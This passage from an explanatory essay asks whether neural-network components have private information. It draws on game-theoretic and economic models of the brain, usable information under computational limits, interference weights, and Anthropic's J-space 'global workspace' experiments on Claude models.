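where $\ell$ is the model's score and the subscripts show which neurons are missing. The paper interprets positive values as neurons producing information that neither could alone. As printed, however, the formula rewards something else. If either neuron can keep the score at 1 and it falls to 0 only when both are missing, $\phi$ is 1. If the score needs both neurons, $\phi$ is −1. This matters for private information, because neurons that back each other up probably respond to the same distinction, while neurons that need each other may respond to different ones.

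The groups were still useful. On the relevance task, removing one lowered ranking quality by 0.14 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for groups found by ordinary clustering. The activity of the game's groups also more closely matched known features of search, such as how many query words a document contains. The squared correlation on this task was 0.63 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.18 for the clustering groups. But the clustering methods used the neurons' activity instead of the synergy scores, so the comparison doesn't show whether the game improved the groups or whether ordinary clustering would have worked as well with the same scores.

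Typically, 60 to 75 per cent of groups had no clear counterpart in the next layer, though this test ignores the residual stream's direct links to later layers. None of these results involves private information, because the researchers calculated the neurons' preferences from outside and the neurons didn't need to know or report anything.

### Brain systems with private information

The economics paper *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2008) models the brain as two systems with three sources of conflict. One system has information that the other lacks, the systems give different weight to the future, and one of them may be drawn to something more strongly than its real value warrants, a pull neuroscientists call incentive salience.

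Because of the first two conflicts, the uninformed system ties consumption to work. An earlier version of *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* summarizes the rule as "work more today if you want to consume more today".

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why such a rule can help. Suppose a short-sighted system knows whether a person's need for a purchase is high or low, and that the two are equally likely. The purchase is worth 6 points now if the need is high and 2 if it is low. It also leads to a loss of 4 points later, which only a far-sighted system takes into account. The far-sighted system favors the purchase only when the need is high. The short-sighted system always favors it, so it would always report a high need.

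The far-sighted system averages 0 points whether it allows every purchase or forbids them all. Suppose it allows the purchase only with extra work, which subtracts 3 points for effort now and adds 2 points later. The short-sighted system accepts when the need is high, because 6 is more than 3, and declines when it is low, because 2 is less than 3. The far-sighted system gets 6 − 4 − 3 + 2 = 1 point when the need is high and 0 when it is low, for an average of 0.5.

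The work requirement is useful only because the systems differ in both information and interests. The extra work itself is wasteful, since its burden is greater than what it earns. If both systems could see the need, the far-sighted one would allow the purchase without requiring extra work whenever the need was high, and would average 1 point. If both cared equally about the future, the short-sighted system could make the decision, with the same result.

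Brocas and Carrillo also find that these two conflicts produce decreasing impatience, meaning that a delay matters less the further in the future it lies. When incentive salience replaces the difference in time horizon, the best rule is a cap on consumption.

Suppose the best portion of food is equally likely to be any size from 0 to 10, and the informed system always prefers a portion 2 larger than the best one. If the other system sets no limit, the average squared error is 4. A fixed portion of 5 is worse, at about 8.3, because it does not vary with need. A cap of 8 reduces the error to about 2.9, because the informed system can still adjust the portion to most needs and is restrained only when it would choose more than 8.

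*Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2012) applies the same approach to a person doing several tasks at once. Different brain systems handle the tasks, and each needs resources to produce the energy for its neurons to fire. The systems compete for a limited supply, which a coordinator has to divide among them. Each system knows how much its own task needs, but the coordinator doesn't.

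For example, suppose two systems each need 6 units and the coordinator has 10 to share. If it divides them in proportion to the requests, the systems get 5 each when both request what they need. But if one requests 9 while the other requests 6, the first gets all 6 units it needs. The coordinator could instead guarantee each system up to 5 units and give it more only if the other requests less than 5. It would then meet requests for 3 and 7 in full, and two systems that each needed 6 would get 5 each however much they exaggerated.

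Under this rule, a system loses nothing by reporting its need honestly, but some of the supply's value is still wasted. If the needs are 6 and 8, a coordinator who knew this might allocate 4 and 6, leaving each system short by 2. The rule gives 5 and 5, which leaves one system short by 1 and the other by 3. A coordinator who tried to correct this using the systems' own reports would give them a reason to exaggerate again.

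These models assume that brain systems have separate interests, which is puzzling if evolution selects whole animals. *An Optimal Brain Can Be Composed of Conflicting Agents* (Livnat and Pippenger, 2006) offers an explanation by showing mathematically that when a brain's physical resources are limited, the best design for a single purpose can contain "selfish" agents that conflict with one another.

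For example, an animal might lack the capacity to weigh food against danger in one calculation. One part could then drive it toward food and another away from predators, with a simple mechanism choosing between them. Either part would harm the animal if it always controlled its behavior, yet the combination might be the best available. The same might be true of an artificial network trained on a single loss, but the proof doesn't show that any particular trained network contains such conflict.

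### Exact descriptions and new predictions

| Model | Players | Difference in information | Payoffs | Role of private information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning game | Protagonists, zannis, antagonist | Only zannis and antagonist see the training example | Shared by protagonists; others differ | Keeps the weights the same for every example |
| Gated game | ReLU units | Units learn from different examples | Shared | Affects speed of learning |
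| Coagent network | Randomised units | Units can have different inputs | Shared | Limits each unit's choices |
| Layer game | Layers | None | Separate | None |
| Neuron energies | Neurons or populations | Each has its own external input | Separate and can conflict | None |
| Hedonic neurons | MLP neurons | None | Preferences over groups | None |
| Consumption and work | Two brain systems | One is better informed | Conflicting | Leads to work requirements and caps |
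| Resource allocation | Brain systems and a coordinator | Each system knows its own needs | Competing | Gives systems a reason to exaggerate |

A game can describe a network exactly without predicting anything new about it. Balduzzi remarks that any neural network becomes a game if one treats its units as players, so calling a network a game doesn't distinguish it from other networks. Any device that turns an input $x$ into an output $g(x)$ behaves as if it chose $y$ to minimise $(y - g(x))^2$. This holds even for a broken thermostat, because the objective only restates what the device does. The layer game has the same weakness, since its objectives come from the activation functions whose outputs they explain.

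Some of the other models have uses that a restatement would not. Balduzzi derives rates at which training converges, and the coagent theorem provides a way to train networks that backpropagation can't train. But these results are about learning, and they would hold even if no component had a reason to conceal anything.

The earlier version of *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* makes a stronger claim for its theory of the brain, saying that it has testable implications that differ from those of models without conflict. In the purchase example, the extra work should disappear if the need becomes obvious to both systems, even though their interests still differ. An experimenter could test this by making people's needs easier or harder to recognise and observing whether they still tie their spending to work.

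## Whether information that is present but unreadable counts as private

In the economic models of the brain, one system receives a signal that another lacks. Two parts of a transformer can differ even when they receive the same vector, because one may be able to act on a distinction in it that the other can't. Information partitions leave out this difference, because in a partition model an observer who can tell two signals apart knows everything that follows from each.

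Logicians call this assumption logical omniscience. It implies, for example, that anyone who knows the rules of chess and can see the board also knows whether White can force a win. Halpern, Moses and Vardi's *Algorithmic Knowledge* says the assumption is often harmless when a designer describes from outside what each part of a system knows, but causes problems when an agent has to act on its knowledge, because the agent must first compute it. A trained component computes one fixed function of its input, so its partition can contain distinctions that have no useful effect on its output.

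### Measuring what a reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to an observer who may use only a certain set of functions, $\mathcal{V}$. The observer receives $X$ and has to give probabilities for an unknown $Y$. Each function $f$ in the set turns a signal $x$ into a probability distribution $f[x]$, and the observer pays a penalty that is larger when the true answer had a lower probability. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that the permitted functions can reach or approach:

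$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right].$$

Usable information is the amount by which the signal reduces this uncertainty, where $\varnothing$ means no signal:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

The result is in bits when the logarithms are base 2. If the set contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, the standard measure introduced by Claude Shannon.

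The measure helps with a problem that partitions handle badly. In the two-number stream that encodes a card's colour and rank, suppose a neuron reads along (1, 0.001). Its readings are −1.001 for black-low, −0.999 for black-high, 0.999 for red-low and 1.001 for red-high. These are all different, so the neuron has the finest partition. But if the permitted functions are logistic curves, the reading provides essentially one bit about colour and less than a millionth of a bit about rank. A logistic curve turns the reading into a probability that can only rise or only fall as the reading increases, so it cannot follow the rank, which goes from low to high to low to high.

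The result depends on which functions the set contains. If it contains every linear reader of the shared vector, all the neurons in a layer have the same usable information, because training could have given any of them any reading direction. To compare the neurons as they are, each neuron's set must contain only functions of the number it computes. A neuron that reads only colour then has one bit about colour and none about rank, and the reverse holds for a neuron that reads only rank.

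### How computation makes information usable

Under Shannon's definition, processing a signal can never increase its information about anything else, a rule called the data processing inequality. Usable information does not follow this rule. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out the plain text from the encrypted text, so both have the same mutual information with the message's topic. A program that analyses ordinary language would learn almost nothing from the encrypted text, so decryption creates information that the program can use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a related theory that separates the structure a limited observer can learn from content that looks random to it, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator.

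Suppose the network's stream contains two random bits, $a$ and $b$. Their XOR is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. A linear reader computes a score, $z = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$, and a logistic curve turns the score into a probability that the XOR is 1.

For any weights, $z(0,0) + z(1,1) = z(0,1) + z(1,0)$, so the two states where the XOR is 0 have the same average score as the two where it is 1. The penalty is a convex function of the score, so giving two states with the same XOR their average score never increases their average penalty. The reader therefore does best by giving all four states a score of 0, which means a probability of one half. The average penalty is then one bit, the same as guessing without a signal, so the reader has zero usable bits about the XOR even though the vector determines it.

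Suppose a neuron in an intermediate layer computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, which is 1 only when both bits are 1, and writes $h$ to the stream in a new direction. A later linear reader can then compute the XOR as $a + b - 2h$, so it has one usable bit.

| $a$ | $b$ | XOR | $a + 2b$ | $h$ | $a + b - 2h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
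| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The partition is the same before and after this step, because the stream already separated all four states. Even a neuron that computed $a + 2b$ would separate them, but it couldn't compute the XOR by switching on above some threshold, because the states where the XOR is 1 have the two middle values.

None of the readers before the intermediate layer can use the XOR, so the later reader has an advantage over them that they don't have over one another.

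For a single component, the permitted functions have to be limited to what it can do in one step, and can't include everything it could work out by combining permitted steps. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes the problem with allowing such combinations. If anyone who can efficiently compute two things can also efficiently compute their sum, and so on without end, the theory is back to an observer who can compute anything.

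In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues measured usable information in two older language models, ELMo and RoBERTa. They trained linear readers to predict properties of words from each layer, and subtracted what the readers could predict from the word alone. In ELMo, the first layer that uses context provided 1.00 bit about a word's grammatical relation, such as subject or object, and the second provided 0.87. Later processing can therefore make information less usable as well as more usable. Because the researchers trained the readers, the results show what a linear reader could extract at each layer, not what any existing component of the model extracts.

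### Three features in two dimensions

In the XOR example, the vector contains everything a sufficiently capable reader would need. Superposition can remove information from the vector itself. Suppose a stream of two numbers stores three features, each either on or off, in directions 120 degrees apart:

$$a_1 = (1, 0), \qquad a_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad a_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

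The stream vector is the sum of the directions of the features that are on. A reader aligned with feature 1 computes $z_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}z_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}z_3$, where each $z$ is 1 if the feature is on and 0 if it is off. Each of the other two features therefore lowers the result by one half when it is on.

| Features on | Vector | Reading along $a_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
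| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.25, this reader correctly detects feature 1 in seven of the eight states. It fails when all three features are on, because the directions cancel and the vector is the same as when all three are off. No reader of this vector can distinguish those two states, however much it computes, so no later reader has private information relative to another about which of the two occurred.

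The component that wrote feature 1 added $a_1$ to the stream in one of those states and nothing in the other, so it can distinguish the two states and the later readers can't. Their partitions therefore differ in the strict sense.

Readers can also differ in which cases they can distinguish. The reader aligned with feature 1 gets 0.5 whether feature 1 is on with feature 2 or with feature 3. A reader aligned with feature 2 gets 0.5 in the first case and −1 in the second, so it can tell them apart.

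An exact loss like the one in this example should be very rare in a trained transformer, because different prompts almost never produce the same vector. The input a writer used also usually stays in the stream or at earlier positions, where later components can read it. A writer's advantage therefore more likely comes from reading a feature clearly, while later readers receive that feature mixed with others.

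Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how many dimensions a vector needs for its features to remain readable. Suppose there are $m$ possible features and at most $k$ are active at once. If readers may do any computation, a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(m/k)$ is enough. If readers must be linear, the number has to grow at least as fast as $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$, and $k^2\log m$ is enough. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the first requirement and nearly quadruples the second. A vector whose size falls between the two requirements can determine every feature without letting linear readers recover them all accurately. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an activation function, which turns a linear reader into something like a neuron, makes little difference.

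These requirements are for the worst combination of active features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves that about $k\log m$ dimensions are enough for linear readers on typical inputs. Features may therefore be unreadable mainly in unusual combinations, such as when all three features in the example are on.

A reader can also avoid some interference by using a different direction from its own feature's. Garg and colleagues point out that the reader's direction needs to be nearly at right angles to those of the other features. In the example, a reader with direction (1, 0.58) gets 1 from feature 1 and 0 from feature 2. But it gets −1 from feature 3, because in two dimensions it can't be at right angles to both feature 2 and feature 3.

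Interference can even help when features tend to occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to compress and reconstruct lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in Wikipedia passages. The networks gave related words similar directions, so the presence of "December" helped them reconstruct "Christmas". If all twelve months appeared together, their effects on "Christmas" cancelled out. Interference from neighbouring features can therefore give a reader evidence about its own feature.

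### Interference in a trained language model

When many connections share a small stream, some components affect others in ways that serve no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied this in very small artificial examples in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured it in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and computer code in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They define interference weights as connections through the stream that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

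The model has 2.9 million parameters and a stream of 256 dimensions. The researchers replaced its MLP block with a close approximation whose units are easier to interpret, then calculated the direct effect of each token, position and unit on the others and on the output, which gave about 331 million connections. They measured each connection's effectiveness (how much it changes the model's predictions) and its helpfulness (how much the prediction loss rises when they remove it).

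In one example, the model has to complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" promotes the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This does little damage because other parts of the model strongly lower that ending's score. The direct path, the attention path and the MLP path give their highest scores to "Mrs", "ely" and "ATION". The correct ending, "E", is the only one that all three score fairly highly, so it has the highest total when the model adds their scores.

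Turner and colleagues estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly sampled connections. On average, 47.6 per cent were helpful, 12.7 per cent had no effect, and about 40 per cent were harmful. Many effects were too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The combined benefit of the helpful connections was about 13 times the combined harm of the harmful ones, and the connections with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful.

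Most connections also had little effect on the loss. Removing the least effective 70 per cent raised it by about 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. For comparison, the whole model reduces the loss by 4.94 nats relative to guessing every token with equal probability.

Interference is widespread in this model but does little harm. This is weak evidence about private information, because an interference weight makes a component respond to something irrelevant without necessarily stopping it from responding to something relevant. One unit that responds to line breaks is closer to a case of unreadable information. It receives information about the token's position both directly and through attention, but these two inputs nearly cancel, so position has little effect on the unit even though some of its largest incoming weights come from positions. The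 model has only one layer, so the study can't show whether interference builds up or later layers correct it.

### Games with limited reasoners

Game theorists and logicians have several ways of describing players who can't draw every conclusion from what they see. Halpern, Moses and Vardi divide an agent's state into its data and the algorithm it runs on them. An agent has implicit knowledge of a fact if the fact holds in every situation compatible with the agent's state. It has algorithmic knowledge of the fact if its algorithm returns "Yes" when queried about it. The algorithm can also return "No", or "?" if it can't determine the answer.

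Anyone who intercepts an encrypted message has implicit knowledge of its contents, but only someone with the key has algorithmic knowledge. Similarly, in the XOR example, a linear reader before the intermediate layer has implicit but not algorithmic knowledge of the XOR. Halpern and colleagues note that one can treat a key either as data or as part of the algorithm. The same choice arises for a component's weights, but it is more natural to treat them as part of the algorithm because they are the same for every prompt.

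An algorithm that always answers "Yes" is right whenever the fact is true, but Halpern and colleagues don't count this as being able to compute the answer. By the same reasoning, a neuron detects a feature only if it is active whenever the feature is present and inactive, or less active, when the feature is absent.

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) brings the cost of computation into games. In its opening example, a player sees a large odd number and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining earns $1. In standard game theory, the player should always answer correctly, because the number determines the answer. If the computation costs more than the extra dollar, the player should decline. A trustworthy answer from someone else would be worth up to $1 to this player, even though it would not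 refine the player's partition. An earlier paper, *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011), calls a related quantity the value of computational information.

Such costs can also lead players to withhold information they don't want to hide. Suppose two players each have a 100-digit binary number, and the numbers are either identical or match in at most two places. Both players win if they correctly say whether the numbers are identical and neither sends more than three digits. A mediator can compare the first three digits, because different numbers can't match in all three. Sending the whole number would break the limit. Under the revelation principle for standard games, a suitable mediator can achieve any equilibrium outcome while all players truthfully report everything they know. Halpern and Pass use a general version of the number game to show that this principle fails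 when communication or computation is costly.

*On Price Recognition and Computational Complexity in a Monopolistic Model* (Rubinstein, 1991) is the closest precedent for unreadable information in a shared signal. In its model, all buyers see the same price, but some can use it better than others. The seller knows whether conditions make the product more or less valuable, and the buyers must infer this from the price. When the product is more valuable, it also costs more to supply, and the seller wants to sell only to some of the buyers.

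For example, suppose a product is equally likely to be worth £10 or £4. The seller announces that the price will be £9.90 when it is worth £10. When it is worth £4, the price will be £3.80 nine times in ten and £7 otherwise. A sophisticated buyer can divide prices into three ranges, so they buy at £3.80 and £9.90, refuse at £7, and earn an average of 14p. A simple buyer can set only one cut-off. Buying only at £3.80 earns them an average of 9p, buying only at £9.90 earns 5p, and always buying loses 1p. Simple buyers therefore buy only at £3.80, and only sophisticated buyers buy at £9.90.

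Like the neuron that computes $a + 2b$, a simple buyer can't get the right response from one cut-off, because that response is the same at both ends of the scale and different in the middle. In a second version, Rubinstein splits the price into several parts and models buyers as perceptrons, an early type of artificial neural network. Simple buyers can respond only to each part separately, while sophisticated buyers can also respond to pairs of parts. This would let sophisticated buyers compute the XOR as $a + b - 2ab$, where the product $ab$ depends on both bits together.

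Rubinstein represents differences in information as different partitions, and differences in ability as limits on which partitions a person can choose. This framework fits components well because training sets each component's reading direction and activation threshold within the limits of its design.

### Whether unread information is only inattention

One objection is that a fact in a public signal remains public even if no one uses it. If one person reads a notice on the wall and another doesn't pay attention to it, the first person hasn't gained private information.

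Economists often treat available information as private when it takes effort to read. In a review of research on company reports, Blankespoor, deHaan and Marinovic (2020) argue that published disclosures "can be a form of costly private information", because investors have to find and analyse them before they can use them. Models of the whole economy treat limited attention similarly. Woodford (2001), in *Imperfect Common Knowledge and the Effects of Monetary Policy*, assumes that decision-makers have an imprecise view of current conditions because they can process only so much information. In *Optimal Monetary Policy with Imperfect Common Knowledge* (Adam, 2005), firms with limited attention make different errors, so they lack common knowledge of events that affect them all.

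The comparison with investors is limited because an investor can decide to read a report, whereas a component can't switch to reading another direction while the network is running. Training can change what it reads, and so can a researcher, as Oskin did by installing a neuron to read a signal that the existing components hardly used. That signal only needed a component to read it, but no choice of weights lets a single linear reader extract the XOR of two bits unless another component has first done part of the computation.

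It therefore seems reasonable to say that one component has an informational advantage over another if it can use a distinction that the other can't, and that a distinction no component can use gives none of them an advantage. This standard is looser than a difference between partitions, but it is closer to what affects a network's behaviour, and researchers can measure it. Having such an advantage doesn't give a component a reason to exploit it. Rubinstein's seller profits by making the price hard for some buyers to interpret. Components trained on a shared loss have no such incentive, and training can favour making information easier to read, as when the intermediate neuron in the XOR example makes the answer readable to every later component.

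## How much of a language model's internal content is broadcast

When one component computes a result that many later components can use, it does roughly what global workspace theory describes in the brain. Bernard Baars proposed the theory in 1988 to explain consciousness, but its central claim is about how specialised parts that mostly work alone share information. Researchers can test that claim in a language model without deciding whether the model is conscious.

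### Isolated processors and a shared store

Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop the theory they describe in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). In the theory, the brain contains many processors for tasks such as vision, language and movement, which work quickly, in parallel and largely in isolation. At any moment, a small amount of information enters a shared store, the workspace, where every processor can read and act on it. Dehaene and colleagues suggested that neurons with long-range connections carry out this broadcast.

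Global workspace theory can easily be restated in terms of information partitions, though it doesn't use that vocabulary. A visual processor that has detected a face can distinguish states that the speech processor can't distinguish until the detection is broadcast. Since the workspace holds very little, most differences in what the processors can distinguish remain after a broadcast.

A transformer's design doesn't isolate its parts from one another, because all its layers use the same residual stream. Training might still produce a division between widely used content and the rest. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) presents evidence of such a division in Claude models.

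### The Jacobian lens

People can usually put their conscious thoughts into words, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for directions in the stream that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the stream vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. A small change to it alters the final layer's vectors at that position and all later ones. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes these effects. The researchers averaged it over positions and a thousand prompts:

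$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; u \geq t}{\text{average}}\; \frac{\partial h_{L,u}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

Here $L$ is the final layer, and $u$ is position $t$ or any later one.

To read a vector, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps, which normalise the result and use a matrix $W_U$ to give every token a score:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

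The output is a ranked list of words. Each word has a J-lens vector, a direction in the stream given by the matching row of $W_U J_\ell$.

The averaging separates directions that make a word more likely in general from those whose effect depends on the particular context. Suppose adding direction A to the stream raises the score of "spider" by 1 in every prompt, while adding direction B raises it by 1 in half of them and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average effect is 1 for A and 0 for B, so the lens picks out A.

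A model has more tokens than its stream has dimensions, so combinations of J-lens vectors can produce practically any stream vector. J-space is much smaller because it contains only sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. For example, if three J-lens vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, positive combinations of two at a time can reach every point in the plane. If only one vector can be used at a time, J-space is three half-lines. The J-space part of any other point is the nearest point on those half-lines, and the remainder lies outside J-space.

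### How much J-space holds

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variance in the stream. They carry meaningful content only in layers from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the model. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from the last few layers mainly show the next token.

The figure of 25 overstates the number of separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, about six of them were present in J-space across the whole band, and only one or two in any single layer. When the list contained only animals, nearly all 80 words appeared in J-space after the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't reached yet. The paper interprets this as the model representing the category rather than remembering 80 items.

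The J-lens may miss some broadcast content. It has directions only for single tokens, so it shows "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot". In the early part of the band, later layers also amplified some other directions more strongly than the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the lens captures only part of the model's workspace, so the true share of widely used content could be larger than a tenth.

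### One concept with many readers

If a concept is broadcast, many different operations should use the same copy of it. The researchers tested this by swapping one concept for another inside the model. They measured how much of each concept's J-lens vector was present in the stream vector, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. For example, if a stream vector has three numbers, the first for France and the second for China, the swap turns (3, 1, 5) into (1, 3, 5). At double strength, each number changes by twice as much, which gives (−1, 5, 5).

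Researchers replaced a language model's internal representation of France with that of China, using the same edit on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The model's answers changed from Paris to Beijing, from French to Chinese and from Europe to Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, points out that one edit could not have changed all these answers if each kind of question had used a separate representation of the country.

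The full test covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The answer matching the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was made at double strength. At normal strength, swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials and swaps between numbers in none. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present in J-space. The model may work with small numbers outside J-space, or it may represent them in directions that the lens doesn't find. The evidence for broadcast is therefore strong for countries and much weaker for other kinds of concept.

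Other swaps changed an intermediate step in the model's reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider, which neither the prompt nor the answer mentions. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which is evidence that the "spider" vector doesn't simply contain the answer "8".

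These tests don't show that J-space matters more than the rest of the stream. To compare the two, the researchers represented each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging the model's activity over prompts that implied it. Only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance in these representations lay in J-space. The researchers then swapped the parts of each representation inside and outside J-space separately, on 90 prompts.

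| What the researchers swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The two J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The part of the representation inside J-space | 61% |
| The part outside J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 6% |

The small part inside J-space had about twice the effect of the much larger part outside it. The last row suggests that the outside part worked mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into J-space.

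### Content the model uses without J-space

Many operations don't depend on J-space. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read eight passages and performed several tasks that required it to recognise the language. With a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in J-space about equally often in every task. After researchers replaced it with "French", the model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. Across the eight passages, answers to these two kinds of question matched the substituted language on nearly every trial.

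But when the model only had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. It could also detect a French sentence inserted into the text. Both abilities must have relied on information about the language from outside the part of J-space that the researchers changed. So a fact can be broadcast while some of the components that need it rely on another copy.

In another experiment, the length of a line of text wasn't in J-space until the researchers asked about it. A model that continues text with lines of a fixed width has to keep track of how many characters each line contains. When Sonnet 4.5 continued such a passage, it broke the lines in roughly the right places, but no numbers appeared in J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered "46". When they asked only for the first letter of that number, it answered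 "F", and numbers appeared at more positions.

They then changed every count in the forties to the corresponding count in the sixties. The answers became "65" and "S", but the line breaks stayed where they were. Results were similar across eleven passages.

The model's handling of line length is the closest these experiments come to private information, though the comparison with game theory is an inference. When two prompts differ only in the length of a line, the components that place line breaks respond differently to them while the model is continuing the text. A component that responded only to J-space would treat the two prompts almost identically. If the user asks about line length, the model's count of the length enters J-space, and this difference between the components largely disappears. Gurnee and colleagues have not identified the mechanism that moves the count there.

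The comparison doesn't establish that only the line-breaking components have access to the count, because any other component with suitable weights could read it directly from the stream. The researchers also say they have not found encapsulated modules outside J-space. Their results show that the model uses some content more narrowly, but not which components, if any, lack access to it.

To see how much the model could do without J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage hardly changed, but accuracy on two-step questions fell close to zero when they removed vectors across the widest range of layers. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its working,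 presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

Removing a single concept also showed that the model can use the same broadcast content differently at different depths. The model read sentences that implied a country, such as a description of a trip to the Louvre and a "famous iron tower" for France, and was asked either to name that country or to name a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the band left the model able to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. Removing the concept from the late part made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases.

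### Whether the network is wired for broadcast

Many components can read the same concept only if their weights respond to its direction. Gurnee and colleagues passed single directions through the next MLP block and measured the size of the output. Within the band, the output for J-lens vectors rose to about ten times that for random directions, while the output for the directions in which individual neurons write stayed close to the random level. The figure of about a hundred in Anthropic's summary refers to the number of components connected to J-space patterns in some parts of the network, not to amplification by an MLP block.

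Part of this amplification may come from how the lens works. It selects directions that consistently affect the final output, and later layers are likely to amplify such directions. The measurement is therefore weaker evidence of a broadcasting system than the swap experiments, which show different operations using the same content.

The researchers also identified the 1 per cent of attention heads in the band that carried J-space content between positions most strongly and accurately, judging by their weights. Wang's map of GPT-2 also includes heads whose output many later heads read, but it doesn't show what those heads carry.

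Disabling the broadcast heads changed J-space more than it changed the model's immediate output. At the worst-affected layers, 67 per cent of the top 25 words in the readout stayed there, compared with 86 per cent when the researchers disabled random heads from the same layers. The most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads.

The effect on reports was much larger. In a separate test, the researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activity and asked it to name the thought. While the model read this question, they added a concept's J-lens vector to the stream. The model named the right concept 54 per cent of the time with the broadcast heads working and 9 per cent with them disabled. Disabling random heads didn't reduce its success. The model therefore depended on particular heads to make content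 from the question available when it answered.

### How far the comparison with the brain goes

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery of J-space a landmark in consciousness research, but they also describe several ways it may differ from the brain's workspace. They know the work closely because they discussed drafts with the Anthropic team, and some of their suggestions led to new experiments in the final paper. Their commentary is therefore not an independent test of the work.

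One of their concerns was "ignition". When a stimulus is strong enough for a person to become aware of it, brain activity suddenly intensifies and spreads about a quarter of a second later. Activity from a slightly weaker stimulus soon dies away. The early draft didn't show a comparable switch in Claude.

Anthropic's researchers then gave the model inputs that blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions, using 16 pairs of names in 40 sentences. In the early layers, the stream vector changed smoothly with the blend. From about the start of the J-space band, it stayed close to the vector for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Even when the blend was evenly balanced on average, the vector in each prompt was usually close to one country's. The part of the vector outside J-space showed the same pattern, though a little less sharply.

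Early components receive clearly different vectors for a blend that barely favours France and one that strongly favours it. Because of this switch, later components may receive nearly the same vector for both. They could still act on which country the blend favours, but they would have lost most of the evidence about how ambiguous the input was. Ordinary text doesn't contain blended embeddings, so the experiment can't show how often the model discards ambiguity in normal use.

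Capacity may also differ. Dehaene and Naccache note that most estimates put human working memory at around three or four items, compared with about 25 active vectors in J-space. They suggest that many of these vectors describe aspects of the same thing, which agrees with the results for word lists.

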